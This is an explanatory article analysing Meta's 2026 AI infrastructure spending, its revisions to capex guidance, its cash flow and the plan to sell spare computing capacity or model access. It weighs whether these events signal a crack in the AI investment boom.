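# Meta's AI Spending in 2026 and the Question of a Crack in the AI Investment Boom

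## What happened at Meta, and what would count as a crack

In July 2026 the financial blog ZeroHedge asked whether Meta Platforms, the American owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, had exposed the first crack in the boom in spending on artificial intelligence (AI). Most of that spending goes on chips and the data centres that house them. In *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, Gerut (2026) reported S&P Global analyst Melissa Otto's forecast that technology companies would spend $790 billion on infrastructure in 2026, up from $404 billion in 2025, and $1.2 trillion in 2027. Meta planned to spend up to $145 billion in 2026, about twice the $72.22 billion it reported for 2025 (Meta, 2026). Hong (2026) pointed out in *Meta plans to spend $145 billion this year* that only the United States, China and Russia have military budgets larger than $145 billion.

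The question arose after Bloomberg reported on 1 July, citing unnamed people, that Meta was forming a business to sell its spare computing capacity. *Did META Just Expose The First Crack In the AI CapEx Boom?* (Durden, 2026) treated the plan as a challenge to the assumption that computing capacity is scarce ("Tyler Durden" is a pen name shared by ZeroHedge's writers). Most of the reasoning came from Rich Privorotsky, who heads a trading desk at Goldman Sachs. The argument was that while chips are scarce, rental prices hold up and buying more chips makes sense, but if supply catches up, rents drift down and the next purchase becomes harder to justify. Chip and memory makers would be affected first, because investors have priced their shares for lasting scarcity. Privorotsky had noticed a small fall in an index of rental prices for Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, and thought it worth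 watching.

Durden also quoted a market note with a different argument, which doesn't depend on a surplus of chips. According to the note, the big technology companies keep spending because each fears falling behind the others. When the first one signals that it can slow down, its share price will rise and others will copy it. The boom will then stall because investors no longer like the return on the next dollar, even if customers still want all the computing they can get.

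*The Meta Crack*, a blog post written the same morning, is blunter. It calls the plan "a tacit admission that Meta's AI ambitions are a flop" and says the company has no choice but to sell access to expensive equipment that would otherwise stand idle. The post makes the same charge against SpaceX, which owns the chatbot Grok and was already renting out capacity to Grok's competitors. The blogger disclosed a bet that technology shares would fall, which doesn't make the reading wrong. But the post infers the flop from the plan itself and gives no figure for how much of Meta's equipment stood idle.

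The plan was also less settled than either piece suggests. Meta declined to comment, according to Axios' *Meta stock soars as Mark Zuckerberg explores cloud business*, but Durden wrote that Meta had announced the plan.

### A company that lives on advertising

Meta earns nearly all its money by showing ads to the people who use its apps, who numbered about 3.6 billion on an average day in June 2026. In its second-quarter results, Meta (2026) reported revenue of $60.8 billion, of which $59.4 billion, or almost 98%, came from advertising. Advertising revenue grew 27% because Meta showed 14% more ads and the average price per ad rose 12%. The rest of its revenue came from other services in the apps ($1.0 billion) and from Reality Labs, the division that makes virtual-reality headsets and similar hardware ($431 million). The accounts had no separate line for revenue from renting out computers.

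Of the four hyperscalers discussed here, the companies that run the largest data centres, three have cloud businesses that rent computing capacity to outside customers. These are Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet, the parent of Google. When Microsoft installs a rack of chips, a customer may pay for it by the hour, and the payment appears in Microsoft's cloud revenue. Meta, the fourth, built its data centres to run its own apps and train its own AI models. Mark Zuckerberg, its founder and chief executive, told investors in May 2026 that Meta had not sold capacity because it thought it had a use for all of it. He added that Meta could still sell capacity if it ever felt it had "overbuilt", and that having this option was part of what gave it the confidence to build.

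This made Meta harder to judge than its peers. Its spending had to pay off through better advertising or through products that did not yet earn much, and an outsider couldn't easily tell how much of a rise in advertising revenue came from the new chips. Meta also had no existing customers to use the spare capacity if it bought too many chips.

### The accounting terms

Suppose a bakery takes in $100,000 in a year and pays out $60,000 for wages, flour and rent. The remaining $40,000 is its operating cash flow, the cash from running the business. In the same year, the bakery buys an oven for $50,000. Spending on long-lasting things such as ovens, or data centres and servers, is capital expenditure, or capex. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capex, so the bakery's is minus $10,000, and the owner must cover the shortfall with savings, a loan or money from a new partner.

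The bakery reports a profit of $30,000 before tax, even though more cash went out than came in that year. The oven should last five years, so the accountant deducts only a fifth of its cost, $10,000, from each year's profit. This yearly charge is called depreciation.

If the owner buys another oven every year but sells no more bread, free cash flow stays at minus $10,000. Profit starts at $30,000 and then falls by $10,000 a year, because each new oven adds another annual charge, until the bakery loses $10,000 in the fifth year. The strain appears in cash flow immediately but in profit only gradually. There may be no strain if the new ovens bring in enough new customers, which is the bet Meta and its peers are making.

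Guidance is a company's published forecast of its own revenue, costs or capital expenditure. If a baker tells the bank in January to expect $45,000 to $55,000 of equipment spending, that range is guidance. Guidance isn't binding, but investors treat a change in it as news.

Meta's capex includes principal payments on finance leases, which work much like buying on credit. Meta's reasoning is that it needs the equipment however it pays for it. Meta also warns that other companies may calculate free cash flow differently, and that the figure is not money it can freely spend. Dividends, for example, still have to come out of it.

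### The events of 2026

- Late April: Meta (2026) raises its capex guidance for the year to between $125 billion and $145 billion, which S&P Global (2026) described as more than analysts had expected.
- 1 July: Bloomberg reports the plan to sell spare capacity, and Meta's shares rise nearly 9%.
- 29 July: Meta reports second-quarter free cash flow of $784 million and lifts the bottom of its capex guidance to $130 billion; the shares fall 8% the next day, according to Semafor's *Meta plunges on AI spending scrutiny* (2026).
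- 21 October: Meta reports third-quarter free cash flow of minus $2.1 billion and lifts the bottom of its guidance again, to $135 billion; the shares rise more than 5% in after-hours trading.
- 26 October: Meta starts a plan to sell up to $95 billion of stock, with $35 billion first and up to $60 billion sold gradually from early 2027, as Deutscher (2026) reported in *Meta to sell up to $95B in stock to finance AI infrastructure*.
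- 28 October: EconoTimes' *Meta Prices $25 Billion Class A Offering at $625 Per Share* (2026) gives the terms for the common shares in the first part of the plan, which Meta had enlarged from $22.5 billion.
- 30 November: Javier Olivan, Meta's chief operating officer, files notice of a small share sale at about $631 a share, according to InsiderPost's *Olivan Javier filed a notice of share sale; launch of Muse Charm* (2026), so the price is still slightly above that of the October offering.

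The market note that Durden quoted advised readers to watch the hyperscalers' share prices for an early sign of trouble, but Meta's shares are a poor gauge. In July the company raised the bottom of its capex guidance and the shares fell. In October it did so again, with worse cash flow, and they rose, which Gerut attributed to revenue growth and the progress of Meta's new AI tools. Microsoft's shares also fit the theory poorly. They had lost 21% in 2026 before the July results, on worries that the company was falling behind despite heavy spending (Fortune, 2026). On 29 July it reported that capex had risen 70%, to $41 billion, and net income 31% (Axios, *Meta and Microsoft report ballooning AI expenses*, 2026), and the shares jumped. Investors seem to have cared more about the returns on the spending than about its size. Meta never sent the signal that the note predicted investors would reward,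 so that prediction was not tested at Meta in these months.

### What "crack" could mean

People who ask whether Meta was the first crack may mean spare capacity, a cash shortfall, or a cut in orders, and each requires different evidence.

Spare capacity means that Meta owns more chips, buildings and power than it can use. The direct evidence would be low utilisation, the share of capacity doing useful work, but Meta's quarterly results don't include that figure. The next best evidence would be the price at which Meta rents capacity out. An owner with idle chips will accept almost any rent that covers the electricity, since the chips are already paid for, while an owner in a market short of chips can charge more than they cost. Zuckerberg said in May that outside companies were asking almost every week to buy capacity at a premium to what Meta had paid. If that is right, a decision to sell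 capacity would be weak evidence of a glut. But Zuckerberg has an interest in saying so, and enquiries may not lead to contracts. Rents across the whole market would be better evidence, though the rent on an older chip like the H100 tends to fall anyway once newer chips do more work for the same money. Data centres add a lot of capacity at once, so a few months of spare capacity after one opens would be normal. Spare capacity that lasted while Meta kept building would be much stronger evidence of a glut.

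A cash shortfall means that spending exceeds the cash the business brings in. On the plainest reading, Meta already has one, because its free cash flow went below zero in the third quarter, which Semafor had said in July would be a first since 2012. But Meta held $90.3 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of June, more than forty times the third-quarter shortfall, although it had raised $24.9 billion by issuing debt in the previous three months. It may simply be choosing to build faster than its income allows. It would be more worrying if free cash flow stayed negative for several quarters and outsiders seemed reluctant to fill the gap, for example if lenders wanted higher interest or Meta could sell shares only at a steep discount. Free cash flow in the second quarter of 2026 was already the lowest since the third quarter of 2022, when it came to $173 million. That earlier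 low is a loose precedent, and Axios' *Meta's free cash flow sinks* (2026) places it just before the layoffs of Meta's "year of efficiency".

A cut in orders means that Meta, or another large buyer, buys less. This is the only one of the three that directly takes revenue away from chipmakers and builders, so it is the closest to what a crack in a spending boom should mean. It would show up in lower capex guidance, cancelled contracts, and suppliers' reports of weaker orders. By late October, Meta's guidance implied that its spending would rise. The company had spent about $85.8 billion in the first nine months of the year, so to reach even the bottom of its full-year range it would have to spend about $49 billion in the fourth quarter, up from $34.9 billion in the third.

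Small changes in these figures are weak evidence of a crack. First-quarter capex came in below expectations, but S&P Global attributed most of the gap to the timing of purchases rather than a retreat. Before the July results, Bank of America analyst Justin Post thought Meta might lower the top of its range by $1 billion or $2 billion after announcing 8,000 layoffs. Meta left the top unchanged, but a cut of about 1% would hardly have counted as a crack. A budget in dollars can also mislead in the other direction, because it rises when chips get more expensive even if the company buys no more of them.

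None of the three has to lead to another. Meta could fill every data centre it owns and still run short of cash, or leave chips idle while its advertising business comfortably paid for them. Durden's headline argument is that spare capacity will lead to a cut in orders, but this is weaker than it looks because a company that can rent out its surplus takes less risk when it buys too much. The plan to sell capacity might well keep Meta's orders high. Zuckerberg said roughly this in May. Investors, by contrast, could bring about a cut in orders even if there were no spare capacity anywhere. A cash shortfall would force a cut only once Meta could no longer raise outside money on acceptable terms.

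The AI investment boom involves many more buyers than Meta. The middle of Meta's guidance, about $140 billion, is roughly 18% of the $790 billion that Otto expected technology companies to spend in 2026. If Meta cut its orders while chips were still scarce, other companies would probably buy what it gave up.

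## What Meta is buying and why the budget rose

Meta's capital spending was about $39 billion in 2024 and has nearly doubled two years in a row. The table shows how the 2026 budget has changed since Meta (2026) published the first range with its January results.

| Date | Capex for the year | Middle of the range | Reason Meta gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 (actual) | $72.2 billion | | |
| January 2026 | $115–135 billion | $125 billion | More investment in Meta Superintelligence Labs and the core business |
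| April 2026 | $125–145 billion | $135 billion | Higher component prices and, "to a lesser extent", data centre costs for capacity in later years |
| July 2026 | $130–145 billion | $137.5 billion | None in the results release |
| October 2026 | $135–145 billion | $140 billion | None in press reports of the results |

Meta Superintelligence Labs, which appears in the January explanation, is the division that develops Meta's AI models.

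Meta gave a reason only for the April revision. It expected to pay more for components in 2026 and to spend more on data centres that would provide capacity in later years. Neither expense adds computing capacity in 2026, so by Meta's own account, it raised the budget by $10 billion without expecting any more capacity that year than it had expected in January.

The July and October changes are harder to interpret. Meta (2026) wrote in July that it had "narrowed" its range. Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) used the same word for the October change, while Moadel (2026), in *Meta Falls 3% as Higher AI Spending Outlook Overshadows Earnings Beat*, treated it as an increase that had unsettled investors. Both descriptions are fair, because as the year goes on, Meta has spent more of the money and knows more about the rest, so it can rule out the lowest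 totals without having decided to buy anything new. The October change can't have surprised many analysts, because Gerut reported that their average forecast for 2026 had already reached about $140 billion before the results, the middle of the range Meta then announced.

### The parts of a data centre

Meta's capex is almost entirely outright purchases. In the first half of 2026, it spent $49.1 billion on property and equipment and $1.8 billion on the principal of finance leases. Property and equipment includes both land in Louisiana and memory chips, which take different amounts of time to obtain.

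The slow part is the site: land, a building, a connection to the electricity grid, and the transformers, backup generators and cooling that keep the machines running. Construction takes years, so Meta has to commit to a site long before it knows how much computing it will want there. (The electricity itself is a running cost and does not count as capex.)

Meta can order the equipment inside a data center much later than the building itself, and can postpone it more easily if plans change. AI chips do the arithmetic, and servers house them alongside ordinary processors. Memory next to the chips supplies data quickly, so that they don't sit idle. Networking equipment links thousands of chips so that they can work on the same model at once.

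The equipment costs more than the site. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, estimated in August 2025 that an AI data centre drawing one gigawatt of electricity costs $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion goes to Nvidia. A gigawatt is roughly the average consumption of 800,000 American homes. Huang sells the equipment and was describing a site filled with Nvidia products, so his figures are only a rough guide to what Meta pays. If they are about right, components make up roughly 60% of the total. At that cost, $140 billion would buy between 2.3 and 2.8 gigawatts, although some of the money pays for half-finished sites and some for equipping buildings that Meta started earlier.

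Capex also leaves out some of the computing that Meta uses. In January Meta listed "third-party cloud spend", meaning rent for other companies' computers, among the costs that would raise its expenses in 2026. *大摩重算Meta这本账* (2026), a Chinese news brief from 新浪财经, reports that in November Morgan Stanley described Meta as still getting computing power both by building and by signing contracts with the large cloud companies. The bank also raised its forecast of Meta's 2027 operating expenses by $14 billion. Meta was therefore renting a large amount of computing power, although it was reportedly preparing to rent out spare capacity of its own.

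### Sites, power and Meta Compute

Meta's plans center on two sites. Prometheus, in New Albany, Ohio, is a one-gigawatt cluster that Meta scheduled to come online in 2026. Meta planned for Hyperion, in Richland Parish, Louisiana, to reach two gigawatts by 2030 and said it could eventually grow to five. Meta leases the Hyperion buildings from a joint venture, so much of their cost falls outside its capex. It has also announced sites in El Paso, Texas, and Lebanon, Indiana, each designed to reach one gigawatt and due to open in 2027 or 2028.

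Those sizes are targets for finished sites. A one-gigawatt campus opens in stages, and its first building may draw a small fraction of that power. The announced total is therefore a poor estimate of Meta's capacity today, and a better estimate of the equipment it will need to order later if it keeps building. Some of the power agreements extend even further into the future. In January 2026 Meta announced agreements with the power company Vistra and the reactor developers TerraPower and Oklo that it said would support up to 6.6 gigawatts of nuclear power by 2035.

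In the same month, Zuckerberg launched Meta Compute, which brought this work into a single programme. Santosh Janardhan, Meta's head of infrastructure, took charge of the data centres, the network and the chip programme, while Daniel Gross took charge of long-term capacity planning and dealings with suppliers. Zuckerberg said Meta planned to build "tens of gigawatts" before the end of the decade and hundreds of gigawatts or more over time.

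If Meta spent $140 billion a year from 2026 to 2030, the $700 billion total would buy roughly 12 to 14 gigawatts at Huang's prices. Zuckerberg's target of "tens" of gigawatts presumably means at least twenty, which would cost $1 trillion or more. To meet it, Meta would have to raise annual spending well above the 2026 level, get gigawatts much more cheaply, or have others pay for a lot of them. Meta can abandon the target without breaking a contract, but anyone who took it seriously in January should not have been surprised that the budget kept going up.

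### Whose chips

Meta buys most of its AI chips and designs some of its own. In February 2026 it agreed to buy millions of Nvidia chips over several years, along with Nvidia's networking equipment. A week later it announced a deal with AMD, Nvidia's main rival in this market, for up to six gigawatts of chips. The first gigawatt is due to start shipping in the second half of 2026. As Meta buys the chips, it gains the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares for almost nothing, much like a rebate that grows with the order.

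The chips Meta designs itself are called MTIA, for Meta Training and Inference Accelerator. Broadcom, a chip company, helps prepare the designs for manufacturing. Meta first used the chips to rank posts and ads. It performs this task constantly and understands it well, so it can leave out features that a general-purpose chip needs. In April 2026, Meta and Broadcom extended their partnership, with an initial commitment of more than a gigawatt.

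Having several suppliers gives Meta some bargaining power over processor prices. It helps much less with memory prices, because chips from Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom all need memory and only a few companies make the most advanced kind.

### How much of the rise is price

Suppose a company plans to spend $100 on data centres, $60 of it on components and $40 on everything else. If component prices then rise by 20%, the same components cost $72 and the same plan costs $112. The budget has gone up by 12% (20% of the 60% spent on components), and the company gets nothing extra for it.

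On the same assumptions, components would account for $75 billion of the $125 billion midpoint of Meta's January range. A 20% rise in their prices would add $15 billion. Meta raised its range by only $10 billion in April, so higher prices alone would have used up the entire increase, and Meta would also have had to drop about $5 billion of purchases.

That is probably too extreme, since Meta said that part of the increase was for data centres. If "to a lesser extent" means that components explain more than half of the $10 billion, then higher component prices added between $5 billion and $10 billion. On a $75 billion components bill, that implies prices about 7% to 13% higher than Meta had assumed in January. The rise would have been steeper on what Meta still had to buy, because it had already spent $19.8 billion of the year's budget by the end of March. These estimates assume that the 60%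 share is right and that Meta did not quietly cut its orders to stay within the new range.

The most likely reason the budget rose is the price of memory. It had been climbing since late 2025, as manufacturers shifted production towards the type used with AI chips, leaving less ordinary memory for other buyers.

Higher prices can explain almost all of the April revision, but only a modest part of the budget's growth since 2025. Spending would rise from $72.2 billion in 2025 to $140 billion in 2026, an increase of about $68 billion, or 94%. If components cost 20% more in 2026 and no other prices changed, Meta's 2026 purchases would have cost $125 billion at 2025 prices. About $15 billion of the increase would then come from higher prices and $53 billion from larger purchases, so Meta would be buying roughly 73% more than in 2025. Even if component prices had doubled, it would still be buying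 about a fifth more.

(There is a complication in what counts as a price rise. If a new chip costs 20% more than last year's and does twice the work, the cost of computing has fallen, even though the cost of a chip has gone up. Meta's phrase, "higher component pricing", sounds more like paying extra for the same thing, but the company did not say.)

Higher component prices were evidence against a crack in the AI boom, at least in April. Suppliers can raise prices when buyers are competing for what they make, and a buyer with too many chips doesn't usually agree to pay more for additional ones. Conversely, if component prices fell by 20%, Meta could cut a $140 billion budget by nearly $17 billion and still build everything it had planned. The press would call that a retreat, even though Meta would be getting the same equipment for less money. The price drop would still hurt memory makers as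 much as a real cut in orders.

### What Meta might spend in 2027

Meta had given no figure for 2027 by early December. *$70 Billion Forecasting Gap* (Prior, 2026) pointed out that Meta usually publishes its first capex range for a year with the previous year's final results. Those come out in January. Susan Li, the chief financial officer, had indicated only that Meta expected to keep investing aggressively. Meta had been more specific in October 2025, when it warned that capex growth in 2026 would be "notably larger".

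Outside forecasts are high and fairly close together. According to Prior, the credit-rating agency S&P Global Ratings expects Meta to spend more than $225 billion in 2027 and $252 billion in 2028, while analysts who follow the stock expect about $210 billion and $227 billion. The analysts' 2027 forecast has hardly changed since late July, when 中财网's *Meta资本支出或大幅上调 2027年规模将超2000亿* (2026), another Chinese news report, put it at $210 billion to $215 billion. That report gave a higher figure for 2028, $265 billion.

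Most of the increase in Meta's spending rate, from $140 billion a year to $210 billion or more, has to happen before 2027 begins. To finish 2026 within its guidance, Meta must spend between $49 billion and $59 billion in the fourth quarter alone. Four quarters at that rate come to between $197 billion and $237 billion, a range that includes both S&P's forecast and the analysts'.

Meta could therefore spend 50% more in 2027 than in 2026 without increasing its quarterly spending after December. Chipmakers report their sales every quarter, and a customer whose spending has levelled off no longer contributes to their growth, however large its annual total. A slowdown in orders would probably appear in the quarterly figures well before it appeared in Meta's annual guidance.

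The fourth quarter could also fall short for a dull reason, if equipment due in December arrives in January.

### What the capacity is for

Meta needs computing power for roughly three kinds of work. The oldest is choosing which posts and ads to show each person. Every time someone opens Instagram, Meta's models score many candidates in a fraction of a second, and more computing power lets Meta run bigger models that make better guesses. The second is training new AI models, which may take thousands of chips working together for weeks or months before there is anything to release. The third is running the finished models, for example when an assistant answers someone's question.

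The computing needed for ranking grows with the number of people using the apps and the size of the models Meta chooses to run. Meta can always train a bigger model, so the computing it uses for training depends largely on its ambitions, which it sets partly by watching its rivals. The computing needed for assistants depends on how many people use them and how heavily, which Meta can't know in advance.

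In January Meta put all of this under two headings, the Superintelligence Labs and the core business. It gave more detail in October, when it set out its share sale. According to 东方财富网's *Meta预计2026年资本开支最高1450亿美元* (2026), a Chinese report on the plan, Meta said AI had already improved engagement and advertising, and that it would invest next in "personal superintelligence", AI agents for consumers and businesses, and AI glasses. Some of the money will come from virtual reality, since Meta also said in October that it would shift investment away from Reality Labs.

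Meta's January, April and July results releases do not break down the budget by use, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether $140 billion is sensible. If most of the money goes to ranking, Meta is expanding a system that already brings in almost all of its revenue, whereas spending most of it on training would be a much more speculative investment. Li told investors in October that the AI lab's returns would take longer to arrive than those from the core business.

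The assistants make forecasting harder still. 东方财富网's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026) reported Zuckerberg's plan to make Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, ten times more efficient in its use of computing within a year. If that works, Muse will need a tenth of the chips at current usage, but as many as before if usage grows tenfold. Meta has to order buildings and power years before it knows which case is closer to the truth, and it would not be unusual for its estimate to be off by a factor of two or three.

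Meta has a decent reason not to publish a split, since it would soon be out of date. General-purpose chips from Nvidia or AMD can train a model one month and run an assistant the next, though chips designed for ranking are less adaptable. This flexibility lets Meta move chips to other work if one of its bets disappoints. It also makes spare capacity hard to see from outside, because a company can nearly always find something for an idle chip to do, and that work may be worth far less than the chip cost.

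## The plan to sell spare computing capacity

In May 2026 Zuckerberg told Meta's annual shareholder meeting that selling computing power was "definitely on the table". According to TechRadar's *Meta cloud computing business ‘definitely on the table’, Mark Zuckerberg says*, he expected Meta to use all the capacity it was set to build, and would sell some only if it ended up with a surplus. He also said that some outside companies were asking to buy computing power, while others wanted an API, a service that lets a customer's software send requests to an AI model and charges for the answers.

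Meta appeared to be acting on the fallback by 1 July, when Griffin and Wagner reported in *Meta building cloud business to sell excess AI compute* that it was forming a business to sell its "excess" computing power. Unnamed sources in the article, the Bloomberg story behind ZeroHedge's question, placed the business inside Meta Compute, under Janardhan, Gross and Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick. Meta had not settled on a product and could still change its plans. On 9 July Zuckerberg confirmed that the company was exploring sales and said that a cloud business "makes sense", as Dina (2026) reported in *Zuckerberg*.

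Bloomberg described the capacity as "excess," which could suggest to anyone who remembered the condition Zuckerberg set in May that Meta had overbuilt. When Zuckerberg next spoke to analysts, however, he described a shortage.

Before he did, a possible customer emerged. The New York Times reported on 17 July that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was in early talks to rent capacity from Meta. The News International's *Meta, Anthropic seek $10 billion AI compute lease deal* (2026) reports that the proposed agreement would last two years, with monthly payments totalling more than $10 billion. ServerNews' *Anthropic ведёт переговоры с Meta об аренде её вычислительных мощностей* (2026), a Russian account of the same story, reports that Anthropic had approached Meta in June about a data centre in Georgia and that there was no guarantee of a deal. Ten billion dollars over two years is about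 $417 million a month, a third of the $1.25 billion a month that Constantin's *Anthropic is in early talks to lease $10 billion in compute* (2026) gives for Anthropic's existing arrangement with SpaceX.

Zuckerberg gave his fullest explanation on the earnings call of 29 July, transcribed in *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (Meta, 2026). He told analysts that Meta was getting many offers for its computing power at a significant premium over what it had paid, but he spoke only of "potentially" selling it. He made it clear that he would rather be "selling intelligence", meaning AI models and services, on which he expected a much higher margin than on renting out the machines. He said it would be "foolish" to sell all the computing power for a short-term profit. Roytburg (2026), in *Meta stock drops 10% as free cash flow gets crushed*, took his remarks as confirmation that Meta planned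 to enter the cloud business, which is somewhat stronger than what he said.

On the same call, Li misspoke when she said that Meta was "demand constrained" and expected to remain so. A footnote in Meta's transcript corrects "demand" to "supply", meaning that Meta had less computing power than it could use. The rest of her answer makes sense only with the correction, because she then said that Meta had numerous profitable places to put more computing power. Roytburg repeated "demand" but explained the meaning correctly.

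By the October call, Meta had created a business unit to sell intelligence, as Zuckerberg preferred. He argued that training a model is a large fixed cost, so a company that has paid for a leading model should sell as much use of it as it can at a high margin. Meta had therefore set up an enterprise platform to sell access to its models, along with a coding tool and other services for businesses. In the abridged Chinese translation of the call in Eastmoney's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！* (2026), Zuckerberg does not mention renting out raw computing capacity in his opening remarks.

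### What Meta was selling by December 2026

By July, Meta had launched one of the two products and was selling access to its Muse Spark 1.1 model through a public API. American developers could also use the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models from many companies. Li described the price only as "competitive" and said the early results were encouraging. Meta later added Muse Wonder, a more capable model it released in October, to the enterprise platform.

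In October, Zuckerberg described a way to sell Meta's own models, which is narrower than the plan Bloomberg reported. Griffin and Wagner compared that plan to Bedrock, an Amazon service on which customers choose among models from several developers.

Meta had made much less progress in selling raw capacity. By early December there was no public sign of a price list, a launch date or a signed customer, and the talks with Anthropic had not led to any announced contract. Companies do sign such contracts privately, so the lack of an announcement proves little on its own, but Meta's accounts provide better evidence. In the third quarter the apps brought in $1.1 billion of revenue from sources other than advertising, and Li attributed most of it to paid messaging on WhatsApp and to subscriptions. Together with $63.1 billion from advertising and $443 million from Reality Labs, this accounts for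 all of the $64.6 billion total. A deal on the terms reported for Anthropic would have brought in $1.25 billion a quarter, more than all of the apps' non-advertising revenue. Meta was therefore not earning anything close to that from renting out capacity by the end of September, though it may have signed a contract since.

The business that moved share prices in July had, as far as anyone outside could tell, no revenue to speak of five months later.

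### What each product demands of a seller

With raw capacity, or "bare metal", the customer rents the machines and does almost everything else itself. The seller provides a building with power and cooling, working chips, a fast network between them, and staff to replace failed parts. It also has to keep the tenant's data and software separate from its own, which matters a lot when the tenant is a rival AI company. A few large tenants can fill a site, so the seller doesn't need a large sales force, but it has to be confident that those tenants will keep paying.

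A company that sells access to hosted models keeps control of the machines and charges for their output, usually by the token, a small piece of text. It needs a model that customers want, software that runs many customers' requests on the same chips, billing, technical support and reliable service. It also has to keep persuading customers to stay, since a developer can often switch to another model in an afternoon. Zuckerberg said in July that selling such services to large companies would be "somewhat of a new muscle" for Meta.

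The two also differ in who pays for an idle chip. A tenant owes rent on the chips it leases whether or not it uses them, but when a hosted model gets few requests, the seller pays for the idle chips. In return, the seller can use those chips for something else. Meta can move chips from its API to its own apps overnight, but it can't take back a building that it has leased to Anthropic for two years.

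That makes a lease harder to reconcile with Meta's other statements in July. Li told analysts that Meta was trying to maximise its capacity for 2026 and 2027, and that near-term capacity was more valuable than later capacity. A two-year lease signed that summer would have given up some of the capacity for those years. She also said that selling computing power would help to fund the building programme while Meta kept "the compute when we need it". An API could do both, whereas a long lease would raise money but prevent Meta from using the leased computing power when it needed it.

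Sid Nag, an analyst at the research firm Tekonyx, nevertheless thought raw capacity was the better fit. In Fierce Network's *Meta is building a cloud business to sell excess compute capacity*, he argued that the market could support a fourth hyperscaler "but not a fourth full stack cloud", meaning one that also offers the databases, security and developer tools that ordinary companies expect. Amazon, Microsoft and Google took decades to build those. Nag advised Meta to sell bare metal to sophisticated buyers who don't need those services. This makes sense if the aim is to earn rent quickly, but Zuckerberg wanted a higher margin, and he chose the product that Meta had less experience selling.

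Meta couldn't rent out all of its computing capacity, either. Most AI developers have written their software for chips available from several sellers, mainly Nvidia's, so they would have little use for the MTIA chips that Meta designed to rank its own ads. SiliconANGLE's *Meta shares jump 9% on reported plan to offer AI infrastructure services* (2026) raised the possibility that Meta would also offer its newer in-house chips, but customers would have to adapt their software first and would presumably want a discount in return.

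### Why one story helped Meta and hurt its rivals

Meta's shares closed 8.8% higher on 1 July, according to SiliconANGLE. CoreWeave's fell 13.9% and Nebius's fell 17%. Both are neoclouds, which mainly rent out AI chips.

Meta's value rose by far more than any rental income it could then expect. Meta has about 2.6 billion shares, so even at $500 each, an 8.8% rise comes to more than $110 billion. The Anthropic deal, which nobody had yet reported, would have brought in $10 billion over two years before costs. Investors had worried for months that Meta would spend more than $100 billion a year on equipment and get nothing in return. They probably bid up the shares because they would lose much less from a failure of Meta's own AI products if it could rent the equipment to somebody else.

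For the neoclouds, the news meant a very large new competitor. Even a small fall in rents can hurt them badly. If a company takes in $100 of rent and has $90 of costs, most of them fixed, a 5% fall in rents halves its profit. Meta could absorb the same fall because its advertising revenue covers its costs. CoreWeave also risked losing future business from Meta, one of its big customers. Meta would still be bound by contracts it had already signed, but a company with spare chips is less likely to renew them.

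The share moves could mean that investors expected enough demand for Meta to find customers for its chips, but not enough to keep rental prices where they were. If investors had expected a general glut, they should have seen little value in Meta's plan, because few customers would have needed the chips. CoreWeave's shares should not have fallen so far on news of one more seller if investors had expected the shortage to continue as before. But the moves also fit a fear that CoreWeave would lose Meta as a customer. One day's trading can't show which explanation is right, or how many of Meta's chips were idle.

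### Weak demand, or a hedge?

Semafor's *Meta cashes in on its excesses* (2026) took the plan as a sign that Meta's own AI models weren't being used enough. On this view, Meta had built for a success that hadn't come, and renting out computing capacity would keep it relevant in AI while it tried to catch up. But if outsiders were offering more than Meta had paid, as Zuckerberg said, the plan looks more like a hedge, because Meta could rent out any surplus at a profit.

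The Next Web's *Meta wants to rent out its spare AI compute* (2026) offered a more ordinary explanation, which is compatible with either. The surplus may be temporary, as can happen when a large data centre opens, because companies time their building to forecasts rather than to present demand. The article went further and called Meta's surplus "real and growing", but it supported this with a list of sites under construction and contracts for outside capacity, which are evidence of Meta's future capacity and don't show that it had any to spare in July.

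Meta was still buying computing power from other companies, which suggests that it did not have more than it could use. It had recently arranged for about 1.6 gigawatts from Crusoe, a data centre developer, and it had large deals with CoreWeave, Google and Oracle. Its costs for other companies' clouds were still rising in the third quarter. Some of this spending may come from contracts that Meta signed when it was shorter of chips, which makes it weaker evidence of current need. Even so, Meta would be unlikely to add gigawatts if it had plainly overbuilt.

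On the July call, Douglas Anmuth of JP Morgan asked Zuckerberg whether Meta was buying and selling computing capacity at the same time because of timing or because different chips suit different jobs. Zuckerberg gave neither reason, replying that there was nowhere near enough computing power to meet demand, so outsiders wanted Meta's capacity and Meta had valuable uses for it too. This explains why Meta had offers, but not why a company that short of computing power would accept any of them. As far as is publicly known, Meta had not accepted any by December.

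The best evidence for weak demand, which Semafor did not mention, is that Meta was paying more and more to use other companies' models. Li listed "third-party AI token costs" among the main reasons that Meta's expenses rose in the second quarter, and the same item came up again in the third. This suggests that Meta's own models were not good enough for some of its staff's work, since Meta could otherwise have run them on its own chips. But Google had rationed Meta's access to its Gemini models because it could not spare the computing power. That suggests computing power was scarce, which is evidence against the view that Meta's plan revealed a glut.

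So Semafor may have been right about Meta's models and Durden still wrong about the market. SpaceX shows how both can happen. In February it bought xAI, the developer of Grok, along with xAI's huge data centre in Memphis. It then rented capacity there to Anthropic and made a deal with Google, although both compete with Grok. SiliconANGLE put the two contracts at $2.35 billion a month, or about $28 billion a year. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that the strategy could help xAI reach more than $50 billion of revenue by 2028. If SpaceX had needed all those chips for Grok, it would presumably have kept them. But competitors would not have agreed to pay billions for the spare capacity if they could easily have found it elsewhere.

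Unlike SpaceX, Meta can always use spare chips for ranking in its advertising system, which serves 3.6 billion people. Meta may have had some capacity without an obvious use in July, but in September it launched Muse, its personal agent, which used so much computing power that Meta had not yet rolled it out worldwide by late October. That may be part of the reason Zuckerberg stopped talking about leases.

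The timing of Anthropic's approach also supports Zuckerberg's account. Anthropic went to Meta in June, before Bloomberg had reported any plan to sell, so at least one serious buyer came forward without being prompted by that report. The only other evidence for the offers is Zuckerberg's word. He has not disclosed who made them, how much capacity they covered or how large the premium was.

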